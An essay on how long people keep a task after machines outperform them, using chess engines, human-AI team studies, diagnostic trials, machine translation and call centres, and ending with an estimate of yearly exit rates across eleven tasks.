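IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Kasparov had won their previous match 4–2, however, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that the 1997 result doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It dates the crossover to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, still the highest-rated person, was rated 2851. With a rating gap (*d*) of 51 points, Kasparov could expect to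 score 43% against Rybka. In the same year, a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. So the first win over the best human player came in 1997, and 2006 is a reasonable date for the field win.

The best chess programs, called engines, are now far stronger than any person. Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in 2014, the highest any person has had. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) gives a rating of 3642 for Stockfish, the strongest engine, in April 2025. That difference of 760 points gives Carlsen an expected score of 1.2%, equivalent to about one draw in every 40 games and no wins. Nobody doubts that Stockfish would win, but the exact gap is uncertain because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

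### Amateurs with three computers

Kasparov thought a player with a computer could do better than either alone, because the player would supply the strategy and the computer would catch the blunders. In June 1998 he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov tried this in León, Spain, each with a computer beside the board. They drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the computers may have cancelled out much of his advantage. No computer played alone in León, so the match couldn't show whether the players were improving on the computers.

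Freestyle tournaments could test whether a person still improves on the machine, because anyone could enter with any kind of help or leave a computer to play by itself. A sponsor from Abu Dhabi paid for eight of them between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their American ratings were only 1685 and 1398, but they used three computers and four engines, and in the final they beat a team that included a grandmaster. The sponsor's supercomputer, Hydra, had also entered in two versions, one playing alone and one with human help. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reports that both went out early.

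The amateurs can't have won by knowing more about chess than Hydra. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists other ways a person could help, such as comparing several engines, choosing which lines to examine more deeply and deciding how to use the time. It describes a position in which Stockfish took about three minutes to find the winning move. When someone entered that move and the next few by hand, Stockfish took about 30 seconds to evaluate the line as probably winning. A person with a hunch about where to look could therefore save the engine a lot of searching.

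People often exaggerate how well these mixed teams did. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that a mixed team consistently took first place. But Zor_Champ won the second tournament, in 2006, and the chess computer Hydra had played alone under that name the year before. A team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won two of the other events. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that a 32-processor computer came sixth in the second of these.

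For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances in the freestyle tournaments with about as many by computers in the same years, using a newer engine to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the engine's moves, but slightly less than half the top places when he ranked them by the average size of their mistakes. Many of the computers had more time to calculate, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the freestyle players, but even at its height their advantage seems to have been modest.

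### When did the person stop helping?

By 2014 the advantage of mixed teams over engines alone was hard to detect. After 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, the teams had won 24 games against them, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%. The teams had played White, who moves first and has a slight advantage, in 54 of those 96 games. With equal shares of White and Black they would have scored about 54%, and a lead that small over 96 games could easily be luck. A private engine on very powerful hardware had broken even against the teams, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

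In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best mixed team came third. Kasparov still said that year that a well-run team could beat the top machines, but Anicker thinks that by then a person could only make an engine play worse. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title, who said in 2024 that ten years earlier he had felt ready to face a supercomputer with just a laptop and his own knowledge. By 2024 he wasn't sure that he could help a supercomputer play better.

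People seem to have remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes his methods in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that people and engines had overlooked because it at first appeared to lose a piece. Engines then began using neural networks to evaluate positions. In the championship final, Edwards took 37 moves to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward a single square. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and his next step would have needed more than that, so he tried something else and drew the game.

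Draws are now the normal result at this level. The figures up to the 30th final come from CCLA, the American correspondence league, and those for the 33rd come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

| World correspondence final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% |
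| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because a former champion died while it was under way. Ten players shared the title.

The draws in these finals don't show whether players add a little to the engine's moves or nothing, because a player who only copied those moves would presumably draw nearly every game too. No engine competes alone in the finals, so they also don't provide a direct comparison.

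The redundancy point in chess therefore probably fell somewhere between 2014 and the early 2020s, about 8 to 15 years after the field win. We can't date it more precisely because none of these tournaments set a team against the same engine on the same hardware. The date also depends on which human skill we mean. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, cite research on tournament results which found that once players had strong engines, ordinary chess ability predicted success less well and skill at choosing and tuning engines began to matter. A strong player's opinion about the next move probably stopped being useful years before an operator's help with the computers did.

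### Overriding a machine that is right 99% of the time

It may seem odd that a person could make the result worse, since they can always accept the machine's answer. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two measures of what a team gains. If *P* is performance, *H* the person and *A* the machine, they are

gain over the person = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

gain over the better partner = *P*(*H* + *A*) − the larger of *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*)

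A team of a person and a machine can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. That happens when the person overrides the machine even though the machine's choice was better.

Suppose a machine answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 99% right. A person working alone would get 90% right, and the two make unrelated mistakes.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
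|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | 8,910 | 10 |
| Person disagrees | 990 | 90 |

The person and the machine disagree 1,080 times, and the machine is right in 990 of those cases. Suppose the person overrides the machine only when fairly sure, and does so in 10% of the disagreements where the machine is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. That corrects 45 errors and introduces 99, so the total rises from 100 errors to 154 and accuracy falls from 99% to about 98.5%. The person's judgement is quite good, since they are five times as likely to override the machine when it is wrong as when it is right, but they would have to be 11 times as likely to break even.

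If the machine were right only 80% of the time, the same person with the same habits would correct 900 errors and introduce 80. People can therefore become a hindrance because the machine improves, even if they get no worse at the task. Someone who distrusts the machine will override it more often and do more damage. But the calculation treats all errors alike. If the 45 corrected errors would have killed patients and the 99 new ones only wasted money, the person would be well worth keeping.

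In a similar test with simulated chess teams, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a program that imitates human players rated around 1900 with a self-taught one. A third program chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, the better one scored 40% alone against Stockfish, and the team scored between 48% and 54%. As the researchers made the self-taught partner stronger, the gain shrank and then disappeared. An idealised selector that could simulate how the game would continue still gained a lot from the weaker partner, mostly by using its moves sparingly. The weaker partner still produced good moves, but no realistic selector could identify them.

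### Hotel reviews, birds and chest X-rays

The same pattern appears outside chess. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, teams beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

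Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The researchers used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible but untested. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and this loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Teams that wrote or designed something did slightly better than the better partner alone, though that result could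 be due to chance.

In an experiment released in 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of the problem by having professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image.

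Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI. Radiologists would still be needed for some cases. Their readings also improved when they had the patient's history, which the AI didn't have. An AI that could read the history might remove this advantage.

### Doctors with a chatbot

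Since 2024, several trials have compared doctors using a language model, doctors working without one, and the model alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave six written cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. In 2025, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google tested a medical model on 302 difficult cases from a medical journal and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of up to ten. That same year, Selin Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians with a system that compared each clinician's diagnosis with its own and pointed out the differences.

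| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The model alone had the highest score each time, though the gap in Everett's trial could be due to chance. Training may narrow the gap. In a Pakistani trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI scored 71% with a model and 43% without, but the model alone still did better. In another trial by Goh's group, on choosing treatment rather than diagnosing, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Adding a doctor doesn't always make the answers worse, but it didn't clearly improve them in any of these trials.

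All of these trials used written cases, for which somebody had already talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. The results therefore concern only the last step of a diagnosis. They show at most that a doctor may be redundant in weighing the facts, as Meehl's experts were, and a clinic would still need someone to collect those facts. The models tested are also far behind those of late 2026. Doctors' ability has presumably changed much less, so a new trial of the same tasks would probably favour the model alone by a wider margin.

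A person can still improve on a machine's work while the two are about equally good and make different mistakes. In Neuse's study, clinicians who corrected a model's chart review were about 20 points more accurate than either the clinicians or the model alone. At that stage, the improvement is enough to explain why people keep a task. In chess, that stage seems to have ended by the early 2020s.

### Why the players stayed

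Chess players kept playing after they could no longer help engines play better. In *Blend of generations*, FIDE, the international chess federation, announced a record minimum prize fund of €1,000,000 for the 2026 tournament that chooses the world champion's challenger. More people play than ever, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, argues that they play because they enjoy it and admire the effort that champions put in. Spectators pay to see two people compete under pressure, and an engine's better moves are no substitute for that.

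Anicker thinks the machines helped the business of chess grow. Broadcasts now show a bar beside the board that moves with the engine's evaluation, so a beginner can tell at once when a grandmaster has blundered. Organisers have added faster games, which produce more mistakes and drama. Carlsen has turned to these and to a format that randomises the starting position, which makes memorised computer analysis much less useful, according to TechSpot. One leading player said in 2024 that he wouldn't have entered the challengers' tournament if he couldn't make videos about his games.

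Judging positions is a different task, and engines have largely taken it over from people. Strong players used to settle whether a move was good, and rival schools argued over the principles. In 2013 the commentators at the world championship still worked without engines, although viewers with a computer at home could see the commentators' mistakes. The evaluation bar arrived at the 2014 championship, eight years after the engine Rybka passed Kasparov's rating, and soon became standard. Commentators still have jobs, but they now explain evaluations the engine has already produced, and they usually defer to the engine when their own view differs. Players rely on engines in a similar way when they prepare their openings. The German grandmaster Vincent Keymer has said that people can no longer correct the engines.

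Spectators pay to watch people play chess, whereas a hospital pays for a correct diagnosis, so the survival of chess players is poor evidence about other jobs. The work of judging chess positions is a closer comparison. Machines took over that work within about a decade of the field win, with no law to delay the change and no licence to protect the people who did it.

Even competition between people can suffer if machines remove the uncertainty. Tani reports that organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th world correspondence final, so they started it with 15. He doubted they could fill the next one and proposed postponing it. Correspondence chess is still popular at lower levels, where 180 people entered the preliminaries in 2025. But a player in the final can spend more than two years on 16 games and expect to draw nearly all of them.

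## Translation, and whether workers without legal protection leave sooner

Most translators, like the people who used to judge chess positions, have no legal protection from being replaced by machines. Anyone may translate a manual or a hotel's website for money, and customers can use a machine instead without anyone's permission. If law and the need for someone to blame keep doctors reading ECGs and scans, translators should stop doing the work much sooner than doctors after machines overtake them.

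### The claim of parity in 2018

Until 2016, Google Translate translated text phrase by phrase. That September, Google began replacing this method with a neural network that processes a whole sentence before translating it. On simple, isolated sentences, the new method made about 60% fewer errors than the old one.

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators at translating news stories from Chinese into English. Its raters had scored the translations one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges, and asked which version conveyed the meaning better. Judges who saw single sentences chose the machine 50% of the time and the person 41%. Those who saw whole documents chose the machine 37% of the time and the person 52%. Someone judging single sentences can't see, for example, that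 a company's name has changed from one sentence to the next. Microsoft's test was also fairly easy, because about half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English.

A system from Charles University in Prague has a better claim to being the first to beat human translators. Its developers reported in 2020 that judges who could see the surrounding text rated it better than a professional agency at preserving meaning when translating English news into Czech, though the agency's Czech read more smoothly.

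### How the yearly rankings work

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs the main contest between translation systems. Its organisers pay professionals to translate new texts, then rank their translations alongside the machines'. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), for most languages bilingual annotators see several paragraphs of a document together, mark each error as minor or major, and score every paragraph from 0 to 100. The organisers average the scores and use a statistical test to decide which differences could be due to chance. Translations they can't tell apart this way share a rank.

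In 2025 the human translation came first or joint first for six of the 15 language pairs that had one. These are some of the results, with about 19 entries for each pair:

| Language pair | Score, human translation | Score, best machine | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1st |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1st |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1st |
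| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3rd–4th |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9th–11th |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11th–13th |

Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers, so machines have less text to learn from. In Egyptian Arabic, another of the six, many systems drifted into the formal Arabic of newspapers. But the amount of text can't explain why people still won in Japanese. Some of the variation probably comes from the particular translators and annotators. Annotators agreed with each other only weakly on Chinese and Japanese, and the human translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored 9.6 out of 100, which can't be a fair measure of what a Maasai translator can do.

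Scores also vary with the type of text. The best system for Estonian scored 97 on fiction but 71 on speech, where it worked from an automatic transcript full of mistakes. The high score for fiction doesn't mean that machines have overtaken literary translators, because the test used one amateur story, which the organisers hadn't selected for difficulty as they had the news and speech. Annotators who count errors may also miss that a translation has lost the author's voice.

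Kocmi and colleagues add that the human translations get less editing than a published book or a sworn document, and that annotators may prefer the machines' style. To check this for Serbian, a researcher with translation experience marked 40 documents again, this time giving credit for unusually natural passages. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translations and 3.5% in those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best machine. Gemini still made fewer errors, so style alone doesn't explain its lead.

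The human translation used to do better. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined WMT contests in which professionals had marked every error. The human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The pairs changed from year to year, which may account for part of the drop. In the one earlier exception, Chinese to English in 2023, the human translation placed 12th out of 16. For general text between major languages, 2024 is a reasonable date for the field win, although a contest only approximates ordinary work. For smaller languages it came later or hasn't come yet. The 2025 systems are well behind those of late 2026, so the table probably overstates how well people now compare with machines.

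The contest, which is the main test of machine translation, may no longer be able to settle this, because its organisers have largely stopped asking people to translate from scratch. WMT (2026) planned to have no human translation for many language pairs in 2026. Any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected.

### Correcting at 60% of the price

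Commercial customers began making the same change years earlier, when the machines were clearly worse than human translators. In a service called post-editing, a machine writes the first draft and a translator corrects it. The research firm CSA estimated that this costs about 60% as much as ordinary translation, according to a 2023 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the newsletter Slow Boring.

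A translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour earns $30 an hour. To earn as much from correcting machine drafts at 6 cents a word, the same translator has to correct 500 words an hour. Someone who manages 400 earns $24. Several translators told Lee that the drafts were so bad that fixing them took longer than starting again, and some had stopped accepting the work. Customers kept buying corrected machine translation, and CSA found that it was growing faster than conventional translation.

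Many of those customers were translating documents that they would otherwise have left untranslated. As with cotton cloth, a lower price brought in more work, and CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022.

The number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose 19%, from 58,400 in 2010 to 69,400 in 2021. Over the same period their median pay fell 8% after inflation, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars. A reader of Lee's essay pointed out that the median could have fallen without any loss to established translators, if the 11,000 extra people mostly did low-paid work that hadn't existed before. That is possible, but one British translator told Lee that rates had barely moved in 10 or 12 years, which is a pay cut after inflation.

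The official count also includes interpreters, who work with speech. A rise in hospital and court interpreting could hide a fall in written translation.

WMT doesn't test whether correction still improves the best machines, but there is some room for improvement. For most paragraphs in 2025, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but no single system did so consistently. A person who could always pick the best version would therefore beat every machine. Annotators agreed only weakly, which suggests that picking the best version is hard, much as it was for the program that chose between two chess engines' moves.

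### The jobs that Google Translate prevented

Carl Frey, who forecast with Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, has since studied translators. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares parts of the United States that took up Google Translate's mobile app much more than others. The full study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local labour markets from 2010 and finds that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

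That pattern alone wouldn't show that the app was responsible. A city with many immigrants may use Google Translate a lot and also hire many translators, which would hide any harm to translators' employment. A city short of translators may use the app because it has no alternative, which would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much an area uses the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Any difference in employment that follows from it should be due to the app. The result was in the same direction, though it is reliable only if there is no other connection.

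Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) estimates that a slight rise in machine translation use lowered growth in translator jobs by 0.71%, or about 28,000 fewer jobs in all. The occupation added 11,000 jobs between 2010 and 2021, so on this estimate machine translation prevented most of the growth it would otherwise have had.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the national total. Translators can work for clients anywhere, so one in Ohio may lose business because companies in New York have started using the app. Comparing areas misses that loss, and can also count work that moved between areas as work that disappeared.

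The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and that their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time. More recently, their numbers have begun to fall.

Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in early 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and the society's translators mostly work on books, so the figures may not apply to other translators.

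The European Commission's translation service is one of the largest in the world, and its staff are civil servants with secure jobs. EU law must appear in 24 languages, but no rule requires a person to write the first draft. Politico reported in 2023 that the service had shrunk from about 2,450 people to about 2,000 in a decade. Machine translation can't account for all of the decline, because the Commission was also cutting staff generally and sending more pages to outside translators. The service could shrink without dismissing anyone by replacing fewer of the people who retired.

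### Court, sworn and medical translation

Some translation work is legally protected, but the rules protect different parts of it. US federal courts must use a certified interpreter for witnesses and defendants who need one, if one is reasonably available, so a person has to do the interpreting. In 2024 the US health department told hospitals and insurers that take federal money to have a qualified translator review machine translations where accuracy is essential, which protects the work of checking. In Spain, courts and government offices often ask for a translation stamped by a sworn translator licensed by the foreign ministry. The stamp makes the translator responsible for the text, but it doesn't show whether they wrote it or corrected a machine's draft.

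A sworn translator could therefore switch to correcting machine drafts and still charge for a sworn translation. One who stamped the drafts without reading them would hold the role in name only, like the Cigna doctors who signed denials in bulk.

People have kept more of the translation work in law and medicine, which looks like evidence that legal protection helps workers stay. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Frey's prediction that regulated industries will keep needing people where precise language matters. The same report notes that the language-learning company Duolingo, which needs no sworn translations, replaced some of its contract translators with AI.

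But the protected work is also the hardest. Barbara Leon, a legal translator in Spain, told Lee that ChatGPT would translate the English legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for confidence in somebody. She said there are 20 or 30 ways to translate it, and choosing one requires knowing both countries' law. A mistake in a contract can also cost far more than the translation did, so clients had good reason to pay for a person even where no rule required it. Newer models translate "trust" better than the ChatGPT of 2023 did, which weakens that reason, while the rules stay the same.

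Video game translators also kept their customers for a while without any legal protection. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who runs a game translation firm, told Lee that he sometimes plays a game before its release to find out what a single word on a label refers to. His work fits the view that a job involves more than its main task.

### Call centres

Call-centre workers don't need a licence either, and employers can measure their output by the hour. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts their number worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

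The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio's best evidence that AI is involved is that call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to rise and fall with other office work, but stalled or fell after ChatGPT appeared while other white-collar work kept growing. Companies could also have been reversing their pandemic hiring, though that would not obviously have affected call centres so much more than other offices.

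*AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), however, reports that contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million. The count comes from the industry's own association and includes back-office work as well as answering calls. Growth in one country is also compatible with a fall worldwide, especially if companies in rich countries are closing their own call centres and sending the remaining work abroad.

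Fortune (2026) cites research on eBay, where automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that translation software may now be having a similar effect on labour by making it easier to hire people in other countries. If she is right, machine translation is taking work from translators while bringing other work to Filipino call centres.

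The Philippine industry has nevertheless lowered its expectations for job growth. It had hoped to employ 2.5 million people in outsourcing of all kinds by 2028, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4% a year. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes how revenue is still rising while job growth slows. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be holding back hiring.

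It is doubtful that AI has outperformed call center workers in practice. A forum post, *Where will call center workers go*, argues that the technology wasn't good enough to replace them, and mentions companies that dismissed workers and soon had to rehire. But an employer can cut jobs even if the machine isn't better than its staff. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a company with the same number of problems to solve would need 13% fewer people.

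### Pay and hiring before head count

Machines probably overtook human translators only two years ago, and people still do the work. Nobody can yet say whether translators will leave sooner than cardiologists, who still read ECGs 29 years after a machine first outperformed one of them.

Translators' relative pay peaked around 2010, six years before Google's neural system and about 14 before human translations lost their place at the top of WMT. A machine can push down the price of translation without being better than a translator, by producing a draft that somebody can fix for less or a rough version that the customer will accept. Growth in the number of translators slowed at about the time their pay peaked, but the total began to fall only recently. Hiring shows a similar weakness in other occupations exposed to AI. The Straits Times describes a Stanford study of US payrolls in which employment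 of 22- to 25-year-olds in such occupations lagged behind that of their peers elsewhere, largely because companies hired fewer of them.

American radiologists' pay rose during the years when software began to beat them on some tests. Payment rules help explain the difference from translators. Medicare pays for a physician's interpretation or pays nothing, so a hospital can't buy a reading done mostly by machine for 60% of the usual fee. Licensing also limits how many people can compete for radiologists' work, whereas anyone who speaks two languages can offer to correct a machine translation. Growing demand for scans has helped radiologists too.

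Legal protection probably does help translators keep work longer after machines can do it better, but so far the evidence is mostly about pay. Contracts would make a good test, since some must go to a court or government office with a sworn translator's stamp, while others that are just as difficult stay in a company's files. If companies start trusting machines with the unstamped contracts years before the stamped ones, the gap will show how long the rule has protected translators' work.

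## How long the lag has lasted and whether it is getting shorter

The lag, counted from when machines first did the job better in actual use, was 61 years for telephone operators and is about two years so far for translators. Pooling cases like these gives a rough yearly rate at which people leave a task once a machine does it better.

### Eleven tasks

For tasks that people still do, the lags below run to 2026. A dash means that there is no reliable date.

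| Task | First win | Field win | Redundancy point | Exit | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting local telephone calls (AT&T) | – | about 1917 | – | 1978 | 61 years from field win |
| Running lifts in offices | – | about 1950 | – | about 1970 | 20 years from field win |
| Judging the risk of routine mortgages | – | about 1995 | – | about 2002 | 7 years from field win |
| Judging chess positions | 1997 | 2006 | 2014 to early 2020s | about 2015 | 18 years from first win, 9 from field win |
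| Trading shares in large companies | 2001 | – | – | about 2017 | 16 years from first win |
| Weighing the facts in clinical predictions | 1954 | – | – | unfinished | at least 72 years from first win |
| Picking shares for funds | 1968 | 1976 | – | unfinished | at least 58 years from first win, 50 from field win |
| Reading ECGs | 1997 | – | – | unfinished | at least 29 years from first win |
| Reviewing documents for lawsuits | 2009 | – | – | unfinished | at least 17 years from first win |
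| Reading X-rays and other scans | 2017 | – | – | unfinished | at least 9 years from first win |
| Translating written text | 2020 | 2024 | – | unfinished | at least 6 years from first win, 2 from field win |

Many of these dates are open to dispute. Machines' first wins in radiology, ECG reading, chess and share trading all came in small or simplified tests, and clinical formulas have tied with experts as often as they have beaten them.

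The later dates are no more certain. The mortgage programs date from 1995, but the evidence that they beat human underwriters came only in 2002. The 1976 date for share picking is only the year investors could first buy an ordinary index fund. The date for people's exit from share trading is based on one desk at Goldman Sachs. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeats a date of 1900 for the automatic lift, which would make that lag 70 years. But a lift of 1900 couldn't have handled the morning rush in an office block.

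The most serious gap is the redundancy column, which is almost empty. Outside chess, nobody seems to have kept testing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together as the machine improved, so we can't tell how far into each lag people still improved the result.

### An exit rate

The simplest estimate assumes that people are equally likely to leave in any year after the machine's win:

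exit rate = completed exits / total years at risk

chance that people still do the task after *t* years = e^(−rate × *t*)

A year at risk is one in which people could have left the task, so a case where they still do it adds years but no exit. Three exits in 200 years at risk would give a rate of 1.5% a year. The chance that people keep a task for ten years would then be e^(−0.15), or 86%.

The eleven tasks give a similar result. Counting from the machine's first win, or from the field win where the first has no date, people kept the five tasks they have since left for a total of 122 years, and have kept the other six for a total of 191 years so far. That is five exits in 313 task-years, or 1.6% a year. At that rate, people have an 85% chance of keeping a task for ten years, and they leave half of all tasks within 43 years.

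The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Clock starts at | Exits | Years at risk | Exit rate per year | Chance of lasting ten years | Years until people leave half the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest machine or formula | 5 | 504 | 1.0% | 91% | 70 |
| First win | 5 | 313 | 1.6% | 85% | 43 |
| Field win (six tasks only) | 4 | 149 | 2.7% | 76% | 26 |

The top row goes back to Strowger's switch in 1889, the push-button lifts of the 1890s, the first commercial credit score in 1958, Pipberger's ECG work in 1957 and Burgess's parole study in 1928. The other six tasks are unchanged. The bottom row covers only tasks where a machine's win in the field has a known date, which excludes all of medicine.

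Five exits are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if the tasks were a fair sample, the true exit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.7% a year, so a task's chance of lasting ten years could be anywhere from 69% to 95%.

The sample is also biased, because historians and economists write about tasks that people kept for a surprisingly long time or lost dramatically, and hardly anyone records a dull clerical task that disappeared within a few years. If we added ten such tasks, each of which people left five years after the first win, there would be 15 exits in 363 years, or 4.1% a year, and the chance of lasting ten years would fall to 66%. The rate also depends on how we divide up the cases. If we counted the London and Chicago futures pits separately from share trading, starting from the launch of their electronic rivals, there would be seven exits and the rate would be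 2.0%.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Four of the five finished cases took 20 years or less, while clinical prediction and share picking have gone a combined 130 years without an exit. Tasks that are easy to give up may end early, so that those left after several decades are mostly ones that something keeps people doing. None of the three medical tasks has ended in a combined 110 years. The other eight tasks had five exits in 203 years, or 2.5% a year. The pooled rate of 1.6% is therefore probably too high for reading ECGs and too low for a task that no law protects.

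### Are recent lags shorter?

Completed lags seem to shrink over time, but looking only at finished cases would make recent lags seem short even if nothing had changed. Operators lasted 61 years after machines surpassed them in 1917, and lift operators lasted 20 years after machines surpassed them in 1950. In the three cases since 1995, people gave up the task within 7 to 18 years. However, if a machine first did a task better in 1997, the completed lag can't yet be more than 29 years. Any longer lag from that period is still unfinished and so isn't counted.

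When tasks that people still keep are counted, there is at most weak evidence that people leave newly automated tasks sooner than they used to. People gave up two of the tasks where the machine won before 1980, in 211 years at risk (0.9% a year), and three of those where it won later, in 102 years at risk (2.9%). Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The increase also disappears if the same years are grouped by when they fell instead of by when the machine won. People gave up two tasks in 119 years at risk before 1980 (1.7% a year) and three in 194 since then (1.5%). The increase disappears because people have kept the old tasks of clinical prediction and share picking throughout, which adds years without an exit to the later period.

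### One occupation in 271

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, James Bessen (2016) found that lift operator was the only one of 271 American occupations to disappear largely because of automation. This seems to show that people hardly ever leave an occupation for that reason. The census merges occupations that become too small to list, so Bessen checked every occupation it had renamed or combined. Fox News, which gives the total as 270, adds that 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete.

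One exit among 271 occupations in 60 years is a rate of about 0.006% a year, roughly 1/260 of the rate for the eleven tasks. Most of the difference arises because the two figures count different things. Machines hadn't outperformed people at the main task of most of those occupations, so most were never at risk in the sense used above. An occupation also survives as long as any part of it needs a person.

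A task can also move between occupations. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out finished pages themselves, so employers hired more designers and fewer typesetters. Bessen does not count this as an exit, though many typesetters lost their work.

He also cites the record as evidence against Frey and Osborne's forecast. They and a group of machine learning researchers had judged that 37 occupations, including accountants, loan officers and couriers, could be fully automated with 2013 technology. None had disappeared by 2016. This is a good reason to be cautious about such judgements, but three years is a very short test. Even if occupations disappeared at 1.6% a year, fewer than two of the 37 would have gone by then.

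### How fast technologies reach countries

Economists have much more data on how long inventions take to spread around the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. The researchers usually had to infer when a country started using a technology. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is slowing faster probably started later. For American steam and motor ships, this method gives a starting date of 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent.

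Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports an average lag of 47 years but a median of 35, because some technologies took a century or more to reach poor countries. In the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology can't have started it.

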